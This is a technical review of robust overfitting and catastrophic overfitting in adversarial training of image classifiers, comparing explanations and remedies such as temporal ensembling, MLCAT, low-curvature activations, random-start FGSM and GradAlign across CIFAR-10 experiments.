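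Without the extra data, robust overfitting still occurs in recent experiments. Wei and colleagues' ResNet-18 peaked at epoch 108 of 200 and then declined, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found the same pattern in another ResNet-18. A theoretical result suggests that the decline is not inevitable, even when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) that simplified transformers can fit their training data this closely and still resist attacks on new data, provided that the budget is moderate and the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise.

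Large pretrained models can have a related problem. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) examines adversarial prompt tuning, which adapts a vision-language model by adjusting only its prompts. The tuned models had a higher loss under attack on new classes than on the classes used for tuning, at every learning rate and training length tested. This differs from robust overfitting, which is a decline in robustness on new images of the same classes used in training.

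## Explanations of robust overfitting and the remedies that test them

Researchers have offered at least seven explanations of robust overfitting. If an explanation is correct, training without its proposed cause should stop accuracy under attack from falling after its peak. Most of the explanations come with a training method designed to remove that cause.

A method can stop the fall in accuracy under attack even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The fall happens while the network fits its training pictures more and more closely, so almost anything that prevents a close fit can reduce it. Strong regularisation can do so but leave a worse network, while early stopping avoids the fall with almost no drawback. For each remedy, it therefore matters both how far accuracy under attack falls between the best epoch and the last and how high it is at the best epoch.

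Unless a different setting is given, the researchers below trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Labels that no longer fit the picture

Training labels are normally one-hot, which means they put all their weight on one class, such as 100% cat. In adversarial training, the attacked picture keeps the one-hot label of the original. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that this label is unsuitable for some pictures. If a picture of a cat lies close to the boundary with dogs, the attacked version should have a less certain label. A network that learns to be certain anyway has to rely on details peculiar to that picture, which do not help it classify new ones. This can happen even if every label in the dataset is correct.

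To test whether networks can memorise attacked pictures, researchers replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. Random labels are unrelated to a picture's content, so a network can learn them only by memorising. With TRADES, a Wide ResNet reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on its training pictures. Ordinary adversarial training failed to learn the random labels until the researchers started with the loss on unaltered pictures and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones. The experiment shows that networks can memorise attacked pictures, but not that they do so when the labels are real.

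Two observations bear more directly on the question. The fall did not occur with small perturbation budgets, where the attacked picture stays near the original and a one-hot label remains suitable. Also, training pictures that were hard for one network tended to be hard for another trained from a different random start. Kendall's rank correlation between the two networks' losses was 0.85, which means that about 92% of pairs of pictures had the same order of difficulty for both. Hardness therefore depends largely on the picture rather than the training run. Both observations also fit several of the other explanations, so the remedy is the more informative test.

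That remedy is temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average p of the network's predictions for each training picture x and penalises answers that depart from it:

p ← 0.9 p + 0.1 f(x)

loss = L(f(x′), y) + w ‖f(x′) − p‖²

Here f gives the network's probabilities for each class, x′ is the attacked picture, y is its one-hot label, and the weight w rises to 30 during training. The method also rescales p so that its entries sum to 1. Suppose the average for a picture is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. If the network goes from matching this average to being certain of "cat", the ordinary loss falls by −ln 0.6, or 0.51, but the penalty rises by 30 × (0.4² + 0.4²), or 9.6. The total loss is therefore lower if the network stays uncertain about this picture, though it can still become certain about easy ones.

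Dong and colleagues compared temporal ensembling with other ways of softening or filtering labels. The accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Method | Best epoch | Last epoch | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.7% | 41.8% | 5.9 |
| Label smoothing | 49.0% | 44.4% | 4.6 |
| Co-teaching | 49.6% | 48.5% | 1.1 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.2% | 49.7% | 0.5 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.4% | 49.8% | 0.6 |
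| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% | 1.0 |

Label smoothing, which takes the same small share of weight from every label and spreads it over the other classes, left most of the fall in robust accuracy in place. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling nearly removed the fall by using the network's own predictions to soften each picture's target individually. That difference is good evidence for the explanation that only some labels are unsuitable. Temporal ensembling also worked on SVHN, where robust accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.6% with it and from 46.6% to 38.2% without it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered final accuracy on unaltered pictures from 84.8% to 82.8%.

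### Removing training pictures by their loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found that leaving out pictures with a low loss prevented the fall, while leaving out those with the highest loss did not. This counts against the explanation that memorising hard pictures causes the fall. They concluded that the harm comes from pictures that the network classifies easily even after the attack, which in their view are too easy for training at a large budget.

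Yu and colleagues removed low-loss pictures from the start of training but, to keep training stable, removed high-loss pictures only from around epoch 100, shortly before the fall begins. Removing low-loss pictures also limits how closely the network can fit them, because each picture drops out once the network fits it well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the pictures themselves are harmful or only the close fit.

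A further test suggests that the close fit causes the fall. Yu and colleagues divided the low-loss pictures into those whose loss was already low before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became low only afterwards. The second group caused most of the fall. These pictures had a higher loss at first and the network later learned to fit them, which is close to what Dong and colleagues mean by memorising. The result is therefore compatible with the memorisation account if the same pictures start with a high loss and end with a low one, although Yu and colleagues present it as contradicting that account.

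Leaving pictures out wastes data, so Yu and colleagues proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps every picture but acts on those whose loss is below a threshold. It comes in two versions:

- **Loss scaling** multiplies a picture's loss by whatever factor brings it up to the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 and a loss of 0.1, the factor is 15. The picture then pushes the weights 15 times as hard, so they overshoot and cannot settle on a close fit.
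- **Weight perturbation** shifts the network's weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the low-loss pictures, and measures their loss there.

| Method | PGD, best → last | AutoAttack, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.3% → 44.4% | 48.0% → 42.1% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.9% → 56.9% | 28.1% → 26.9% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.5% → 57.7% | 50.7% → 50.3% |

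Under AutoAttack, a network trained with loss scaling is far less robust than an ordinary one at its worst, even though the method appears to eliminate robust overfitting under 20 steps of PGD. Yu and colleagues expected this, since earlier work had shown that scaling the loss leaves a network open to attacks that rescale its output scores. They say they included the method only to test the cause of robust overfitting, but it is weak evidence for that too, because a network with so little robustness has less of it to lose.

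The weight-perturbation version improved robustness on other datasets too. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 25.7% at the best epoch to 25.3% at the last, while that of ordinary adversarial training fell from 23.6% to 18.4%. The weight-perturbation version's accuracy fell somewhat more on SVHN, from 51.9% to 49.8%.

The thresholds make it doubtful that MLCAT singles out pictures that the attack barely affects. With a threshold of 1.5, a picture counts as low-loss if the network gives the correct label a probability above e^(−1.5), or about 22%, and the network misclassifies some of these pictures. The CIFAR-100 threshold of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, barely above the 1% chance of a blind guess. Late in training, the method must be acting on most of the training set, so it is better described as a general limit on how closely the network may fit any picture.

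### Training on the better half

In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) scored each training image by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack, and called images with low scores low-quality. Many of these images look ambiguous to people, especially after an attack, but few are mislabeled. Different architectures and training methods produced similar rankings.

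They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into a better and a worse half, each with balanced classes. Adversarial training on the better half produced almost no robust overfitting. They also removed the lowest-scoring pictures from the training set step by step. Robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the pictures with ordinary adversarial training, and about 50% with TRADES. When they removed the same number of pictures at random, it usually remained.

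Removing up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet, starting with the lowest-scoring images, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack at the best epoch by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, removing only the very lowest-scoring images raised it slightly. Dong, Liu and Shang do not recommend this as a defence, because removing hard images lowers ordinary accuracy.

The random removals make this a better-controlled experiment than the one by Yu and colleagues, since both versions leave the same amount of data. But the score partly builds in the result, because a picture that the network learns to classify only late in training has been correct in few epochs and so gets a low score. Sorting by this score therefore picks out the pictures that the network fits while robustness is falling. The experiment shows that these pictures are needed for the fall, but provides less evidence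 about what makes them harmful.

### Pictures that a network cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, suggests an answer. It starts from the finding that all networks of a given design misclassify some of the same training pictures under attack. The researchers trained 60 networks per design, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and tested each network at its most robust epoch. They call a picture robustly unlearnable if all 60 misclassified it under attack. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 5,217 were unlearnable for ResNet-18, 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2, and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet, so whether a picture is unlearnable can depend on the network's design.

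The theory uses a simplified model with two classes. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a genuine signal and the others contain random noise. Most inputs carry a signal that the network can detect, but a few carry one that it cannot. Training then goes through two stages:

1. The network learns the detectable signal. Its loss on the ordinary inputs becomes small, and they stop changing the weights much.
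2. The undetectable inputs still have a high loss, so they now dominate the changes. The network cannot use their signal and fits their noise instead.

The paper proves that if every training input has the detectable signal, the error under attack on new inputs goes to zero. If even a few training inputs lack it, the network memorises noise, which an attacker can use to overpower the signal that the network learned correctly. The error under attack on new inputs then approaches at least one half, even though all the new inputs carry the signal.

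This explains how a small number of training images can damage robustness on quite different ones. But the effect is much stronger in the model, where accuracy under attack falls to chance, than in practice, where it falls by several points. The model also assumes, rather than derives, that the network cannot detect one signal. Its training attack alters only the signal patch, while its test attack can alter the whole input, so the test attack exploits noise that the network was never trained to resist.

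An experiment on real images from CIFAR-10 supports the mechanism. As the share of unlearnable images in the training set increased from 0% to 20%, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack widened.

#### Why robust teachers fail

The same paper uses this theory to explain a puzzle about adversarial distillation. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to match the probabilities given by another, the teacher. In adversarial distillation, the teacher is a robust network, and its probabilities replace the one-hot labels. Among the publicly available networks that the researchers tested, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students, the opposite of what one would expect.

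The paper's explanation is that a large, robust teacher can detect signals that a small student cannot. The teacher is therefore confident about some images that the student cannot learn, and its confident outputs lead the student to memorise them, as one-hot labels would. This does not happen when the teacher is uncertain about those images. The paper proves both cases in its simplified model.

The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which for ten classes runs from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for equal probabilities. They compared two teachers, averaging over five distillation methods:

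| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable pictures | Student's final accuracy, PGD | Student's final accuracy, AutoAttack | Fall from best to last (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 7.2 |
| 1.882 | 55.0% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

An entropy of 0.059 corresponds to a teacher giving one class a probability of about 99%. If the last column refers to PGD, the students peaked at about 50% and 55%, so the uncertain teacher also raised its student's peak. Across the wider collection of public networks, a teacher's entropy on these pictures also predicted its student's robustness, while the teacher's own robustness did not.

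The comparison of two teachers does not establish that uncertainty on the unlearnable pictures matters, because a teacher that is uncertain about hard pictures may also give softer answers in general. Either way, the result agrees with the success of temporal ensembling, since both methods let the network remain unsure about hard pictures. It also explains why the choice of teacher matters in self-distillation, where the teacher is an earlier run of the same network. A teacher saved at its best epoch reduced the student's fall in robust accuracy, but one saved at the last epoch, after it had memorised its training pictures, made the fall worse.

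#### A general bound on fitting noisy labels

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a more general result about noisy labels. Suppose that the network's output changes by at most K times the distance its input moves, and that labels contain an unavoidable squared error of s² which no classifier could predict. If the network's squared error on unaltered training inputs is t, then the gap between its error under attack on new inputs and on training inputs is at least

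s² − (√t + Kε)²

An attack within the budget ε changes the output by at most Kε, so the error on attacked training inputs is at most (√t + Kε)². The error on new inputs is at least s² because the noise is unpredictable. With s² = 0.10, t = 0.01 and Kε = 0.1, the gap between the two errors is at least 0.10 − 0.2² = 0.06.

A network that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise allows must therefore do worse on new data, however smooth it is. This gives the memorisation account general support but does not explain robust overfitting. The bound concerns the gap between training and test error, which can open because training error falls while test error stays level. The bound is also not specific to attacks. With ε = 0, the same numbers give a larger minimum gap of 0.09, yet test performance seldom declines in ordinary training. Finally, the theorem concerns noise in the labels of unaltered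 inputs, whereas Dong and colleagues argue that labels become unsuitable only under attack.

### Sharp minima and curved activations

Another group of explanations concerns the shape of the loss surface. Training adjusts the weights to reach a minimum of the loss, which is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. New data shift the loss surface slightly, so a network in a sharp minimum may do much worse on new images, while one in a flat minimum does only slightly worse.

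Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, looks for flat minima by attacking the weights as well as the pictures. As Yu and colleagues restate it, training solves

min over θ of max over v of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y)

where v is a limited change to the weights θ. In each round, the programmer attacks the pictures, moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A sharp minimum is a poor solution to this problem, because the worst nearby v has a high loss.

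The weight-perturbation version of MLCAT applies the same idea, but calculates v from low-loss pictures alone. Its success therefore supports both the sharpness account and the account of Yu and colleagues, without showing which is right. Yu and colleagues did find that the choice of pictures mattered. When they raised the threshold above 1.5, so that the method acted on more pictures, the late-training fall in robustness kept shrinking, but robustness itself declined and training sometimes collapsed.

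Averaging weights from many points in training is another way to reach a flatter region, since the average tends to lie nearer the region's middle. The available figures combine averaging with distillation, as in the table above, so either could explain the small fall of 0.6 points.

Some independent evidence also supports the flatness explanation. Dong and colleagues compared how well four measures of network complexity tracked the gap between training and test robustness, including in networks trained on random labels. Flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was the most reliable. Two measures based on the size of the weights failed to track the gap, as did the curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

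That last result is awkward for Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, who trace the problem to input curvature. They measure an activation function by its largest second derivative. This is 0.5 for SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and 2 for LiSHT, the most curved function they tested. More curved activations make the network's output more curved as its input changes, and a curved output can bring the decision boundary closer. If a score has to change by c, its slope is g and its curvature is at most ν, the distance to the boundary is at least

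(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = g = 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, but only 0.5 when ν = 4. The formula approximates the network as a quadratic function near the input, and Singla and colleagues offer it as motivation, not as a proof.

The table shows their results under 20 steps of PGD. They chose the best epoch on validation pictures.

| Activation | CIFAR-10, last epoch on training pictures | CIFAR-10 test, best → last | CIFAR-100, last epoch on training pictures | CIFAR-100 test, best → last |
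|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT (most curved) | 92.3% | 50.3% → 47.2% | 93.6% | 22.5% → 18.6% |
| GeLU | 65.5% | 50.2% → 49.3% | 58.0% | 26.3% → 21.6% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.6% → 49.2% | 39.7% | 25.9% → 24.3% |
| SiLU (least curved) | 56.2% | 49.4% → 48.9% | 37.8% | 25.8% → 24.3% |
| ReLU (not smooth) | 82.5% | 51.1% → 49.3% | 79.9% | 25.9% → 18.8% |

Among the smooth activations, less curvature went with a smaller fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, as predicted, but not with greater robustness. ReLU had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at its best epoch and was still slightly ahead of SiLU at the last epoch. On CIFAR-100, SiLU's final robust accuracy was 5.5 points higher than ReLU's, but the two were level at their best epochs.

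Low curvature seems to reduce overfitting by making the training images harder to fit. SiLU networks resisted attacks on only 56% of their CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 82% for ReLU networks. The activation function does not have to be smooth, since Singla and colleagues obtained the same effect with LeakyReLU, which has a kink but changes slope less sharply than ReLU.

### An attacker with the wrong objective

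In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker raises the same loss that training lowers, so the two play a zero-sum game. The loss is only a stand-in for the attacker's goal, a wrong label. Robey (2024) argues in a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that the game should not be zero-sum.

An attacker who maximises the loss can miss a change that would cause a misclassification. Suppose the correct label is A and two changes to the picture are allowed. The first gives probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.30 for C. The second gives 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.05 for C. The loss, −ln of A's probability, is 0.92 for the first change and 0.80 for the second. The attacker therefore picks the first change, which leaves the prediction at A, although the second would have changed it to B.

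Alternatively, the attacker can maximise the lead of some wrong label over the correct one, while training still minimises the usual loss on the resulting picture. The BETA ("best targeted attack") algorithm does this by attacking towards each wrong label in turn and keeping the most successful result. With ten classes, that takes nine attacks per picture instead of one.

Proponents of BETA claim that training with it removes robust overfitting. If they are right, this would challenge the other explanations, because BETA leaves the one-hot labels, the hard images and the dataset size unchanged. But a stronger training attack also makes the training images harder to fit, so researchers would have to compare BETA with an ordinary attack that keeps accuracy on those images equally low to show that the objective is responsible. Removing robust overfitting also would not show how high robust accuracy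 is at the best epoch.

### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues argue that, as its robustness declines, a network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, appear on both automobiles and trucks. Detecting wheels lets a network rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but it also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of an automobile. Under a one-hot label, any probability for "truck" counts as an error. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on something only automobiles have, such as the shape of the roof. If an attacker then disguises the roof, the network has few other features for identifying the automobile.

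To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, then averaged the contributions within each class. They compared classes in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, and summed the positive values over all 90 ordered pairs.

| ℓ∞ budget | Epoch 10 | Best epoch | Last epoch |
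|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At a budget of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes rose to about 0.28 at the best epoch, then fell to 0.10 as the network overfitted. Networks trained with larger budgets lost less accuracy, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the networks having fewer shared features to lose. The two losses match only loosely, since between 8/255 and 12/255 the loss of similarity shrank by 39% but the loss of accuracy by only 13%. At 2/255, where there is little overfitting, similarity hardly differed between the best and last epochs.

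Wei and colleagues also analyse a linear model with three classes, in which each class has a feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. They prove that giving weight to shared features, up to the weight on the classes' own features, always improves classification under attack. But adversarial training sets that weight to zero above a certain attack budget. Softening the labels raises the budget at which this happens. The theorems describe only the end of training, not the rise and fall of robust accuracy during it.

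This account has not been tested the way Dong, Liu and Shang tested theirs. None of these experiments made a network keep its shared features while leaving everything else unchanged. Distillation came closest, preserving both the shared features and the robustness, but it also changes the labels, so the loss of shared features might be a cause of the decline or a symptom of memorising. The theory also models soft labels as plain label smoothing, which is a problem because label smoothing removed only about a fifth of the decline in practice.

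### Too little data

The simplest explanation is that the training set is too small. Theorists have shown that even in simple settings, learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs. On this view, 50,000 images are enough for ordinary accuracy but too few to stop an adversarially trained network from memorising them.

The remedy is more training images, such as those that Wang and colleagues generated with a diffusion model. Adding a million of them nearly eliminated the drop in robust accuracy after the best epoch and raised robust accuracy at that epoch by nine points, far more than any other remedy considered here.

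The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because Dong, Liu and Shang eliminated robust overfitting by removing pictures. Both remedies keep the network from repeatedly fitting the same hard pictures. With a million generated pictures, the network had few chances to memorise any one of them. After the worst 30% of CIFAR-10 was removed, the network saw the remaining pictures as often as before, but few of them required memorising. Generated pictures may also be more typical of their class than photographs, which would improve the quality of the data as well as its quantity.

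Fewer generated images might therefore give the same benefit. Dong, Liu and Shang advise choosing extra data for quality, and Wei and colleagues suggest sampling it according to which classes share features, but neither group tested its suggestion.

Generated data can also move overfitting from a teacher to its students. The confident teacher in the distillation table was a very large network trained on 100 million generated images. It is highly robust, but students that learned from it on ordinary training data overfitted badly.

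### Closing the gap and raising the peak

Each row of the table compares a remedy with ordinary adversarial training in the same study, so the changes in accuracy are more comparable across rows than the accuracies themselves.

| Remedy | Attack used for testing | Change in best epoch (points) | Fall without → with the remedy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation | PGD, 20 steps | −1.7 | 1.8 → 0.5 |
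| MLCAT, loss scaling | AutoAttack | −19.9 | 5.9 → 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | AutoAttack | +1.3 | 5.9 → 4.6 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | AutoAttack | +2.7 | 5.9 → 0.6 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | AutoAttack | +2.7 | 5.9 → 0.4 |
| Temporal ensembling | AutoAttack | +2.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |
| A million generated pictures (Wide ResNet) | PGD, 40 steps | +9.0 | 9.2 → 0.2 |

SiLU and loss scaling close the gap between the best and last epochs without raising peak robustness, and removing low-quality images does much the same. They therefore add no robustness if training already stops early. Soft labels chosen for each image and weight perturbation raise the peak by just under three points. This gain is modest and much smaller than a comparison of last epochs would suggest, which for temporal ensembling shows a difference of 7.8 points.

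These methods raise the peak, which suggests that they do more than block late memorising. The best epoch comes soon after the learning rate drops, so blocking only late memorising should leave performance at that epoch unchanged. Memorising plausibly starts as soon as the rate drops and competes with useful learning from then on, so preventing it lets the network improve for longer.

### One process or several

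The explanations based on memorised labels, low-quality pictures, unlearnable pictures, pictures whose loss becomes small late in training, and lost shared features can all be read as descriptions of one process. After the learning rate drops, the network has already learned what it can from the easy pictures, and most of the remaining loss comes from pictures that are ambiguous or beyond its capacity. One-hot labels train the network to be certain about these too, so it memorises their details and gives up features shared between classes. The loss on these pictures then becomes small, and Yu and colleagues find that this is when such pictures do harm.

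Yu and colleagues would only partly accept this reading, because they believe that pictures do harm when attacks on them have become too weak. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* similarly attributes the problem to weakening training attacks. If memorisation is the cause, softer labels should help even with the same attacks, and the results of temporal ensembling support this. If weak attacks are the cause, strengthening them should help even with one-hot labels, which is in effect the claim made for BETA. A study that varied the labels and attacks separately in the same network could show how much each contributes.

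The effect of network size is harder to explain. If unlearnable pictures drive the fall, a large network should suffer less, because it has fewer of them. The Wide ResNet in the 2026 study had less than a third as many as ResNet-18. Yet in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 6.0 points for a Wide ResNet of the same design and by 5.9 for ResNet-18. The larger network may memorise each unlearnable picture more thoroughly, which would offset having fewer of them. The theory allows for this, since a handful of such pictures is enough in its model, but it does not predict that the two effects should cancel out.

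## Fitting the training attack instead of becoming robust

Besides overfitting its training pictures, a network can overfit its training attack. The most abrupt example comes from training on the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, at the original picture x, and moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget ε. If the loss L is linear within that budget, no allowed change raises it more.

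FGSM is attractive because training with it takes only two gradient computations per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, whereas training against 10-step PGD takes eleven. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used a version of FGSM to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in six minutes. The original PGD training code took 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from general improvements, such as a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, training against 7-step PGD took 17 minutes.

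### How a curved loss hides errors from one long step

Suppose an attacker can raise one pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, and the network chooses between two labels. The network's answer is wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The table gives the loss of two possible networks.

| Increase in brightness | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight loss curve | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
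| Bent loss curve | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both curves slope upwards at 0, so FGSM raises the pixel by 8 on each. On the straight curve, this gives the highest loss, 0.60, and the network is right for every change within the budget. On the bent curve, the loss at 8 is 0.10, so the defence appears to work, although the network is wrong at every increase from 2 to 7. PGD with steps of 2 moves to 2, 4 and then 6, where the slope is negative. It then alternates between 4 and 6, and the network gives the wrong label at both.

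FGSM training uses only the last column. If the weights change so that the straight curve becomes the bent one, the training loss falls from 0.60 to 0.10, but the network loses its robustness. From then on the FGSM attack is harmless, so the network is in effect training on unattacked pictures.

Wong and colleagues found some evidence of this in real networks. When they ran PGD against a robust network, most pixel changes ended near the edge of the budget. When they ran it against a network that had collapsed during FGSM training, more of the changes ended between zero and the edge, a range that FGSM never tests.

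### The collapse, and what random starts do

Wong and colleagues named the collapse catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a case around epoch 23 of a CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so an engineer who monitored only that attack would have seen an improvement.

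The remedy in *Fast is better than free* was to start the attack at a random point η within the budget, take one step of size α, and clip the result back into the budget. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Unaltered pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
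| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A step of 16/255 spans the whole allowed range, so wherever the attack starts, every pixel has again changed by exactly 8/255 after clipping. The collapse also returned at this step size.

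The paper's abstract calls FGSM with a random start as effective as PGD training. This is true relative to the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different network under a weaker test, but FGSM scores 4.6 points lower than PGD training in the same set-up. Single-step training can still produce real robustness. On a small MNIST network, an exact certifier verified 96.8% of test pictures at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

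Wong and colleagues thought random starts worked by making the changes to the image more varied, since FGSM from the original image only produces changes of −ε or +ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD's changes during training to −ε or +ε as well. The resulting networks reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was unnecessary.

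They proposed instead that random starts help because they shorten the change to the input. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 produces a change with the same average ℓ2 length as moving every value by about 7/255. When both used early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well, reaching 45.4% against 45.6%. In the bent curve above, an increase of 7 gives a loss of 0.80 and exposes an error that an increase of 8 misses. The shorter step makes errors harder to hide but doesn't rule it out, because a network can also learn a curve that dips at 7.

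Random starts postpone the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, random starts raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer training, a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

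*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a third account, that random starts help a network recover when its robustness begins to collapse. The researchers trained without random starts and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse began. Robustness fell and recovered several times, and the network was still robust at a point where training with random starts alone had already failed.

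### Gradient alignment

FGSM is reliable only while the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point η nearby:

alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

An alignment of 1 means the gradient points the same way at both places, and an alignment near 0 means the two directions are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

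Even a network with a single layer of four filters collapsed in this way, and in that network the researchers could find the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified pixel noise, so small changes switched many units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at budgets as large as 32/255 and in runs of 200 epochs. The penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and removed much of the reason for using FGSM. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) later reported that training took 3.0 hours with gradient alignment and 2.3 hours with ordinary 10-step PGD.

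Two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger perturbation budgets than FGSM. The effect of a random start may also differ between datasets. On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM collapsed after three epochs with a random start but not without one, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat that run with other random seeds.

### Whether training is pulled into the collapse or drifts there

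Training rewards the collapse in the bent-curve example, and several explanations share this view. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) highlights abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked training pictures that fail to mislead the network. The bent curve produces one because the FGSM step lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.10. Training on such pictures distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin reports that suppressing them prevents the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the network learns to respond to the single-step change as it would to a backdoor trigger.

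In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) disputes that training gains anything. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during FGSM training, together with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

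Pan then measured robustness and training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Robustness fell by about three quarters, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and was no lower at the end. On this account, the weights drift across a region where the training loss is flat, so training does not move them back.

The training loss may look flat partly because of its scale. The protocol smooths the training labels so heavily that even a perfect fit has a loss of at least 1.4, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives 2.3. If Pan measured the loss with these labels, a 7.5% change is a sizeable part of the range from 1.4 to 2.3. The doubling of FGSM accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run also suggests that the training loss can fall considerably. But their protocol was different, so both accounts may be right about their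 own runs.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026) sorts most earlier remedies into added randomness, extra penalties in the loss, and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's remedy fits none of these groups. It measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch and, if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, replaces the weights with their running average and continues training.

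Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores for unaltered and attacked pictures. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset had an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack. Four successes are weak evidence, and Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also fails to fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well, and it still needs a multi-step attack to detect the collapse.

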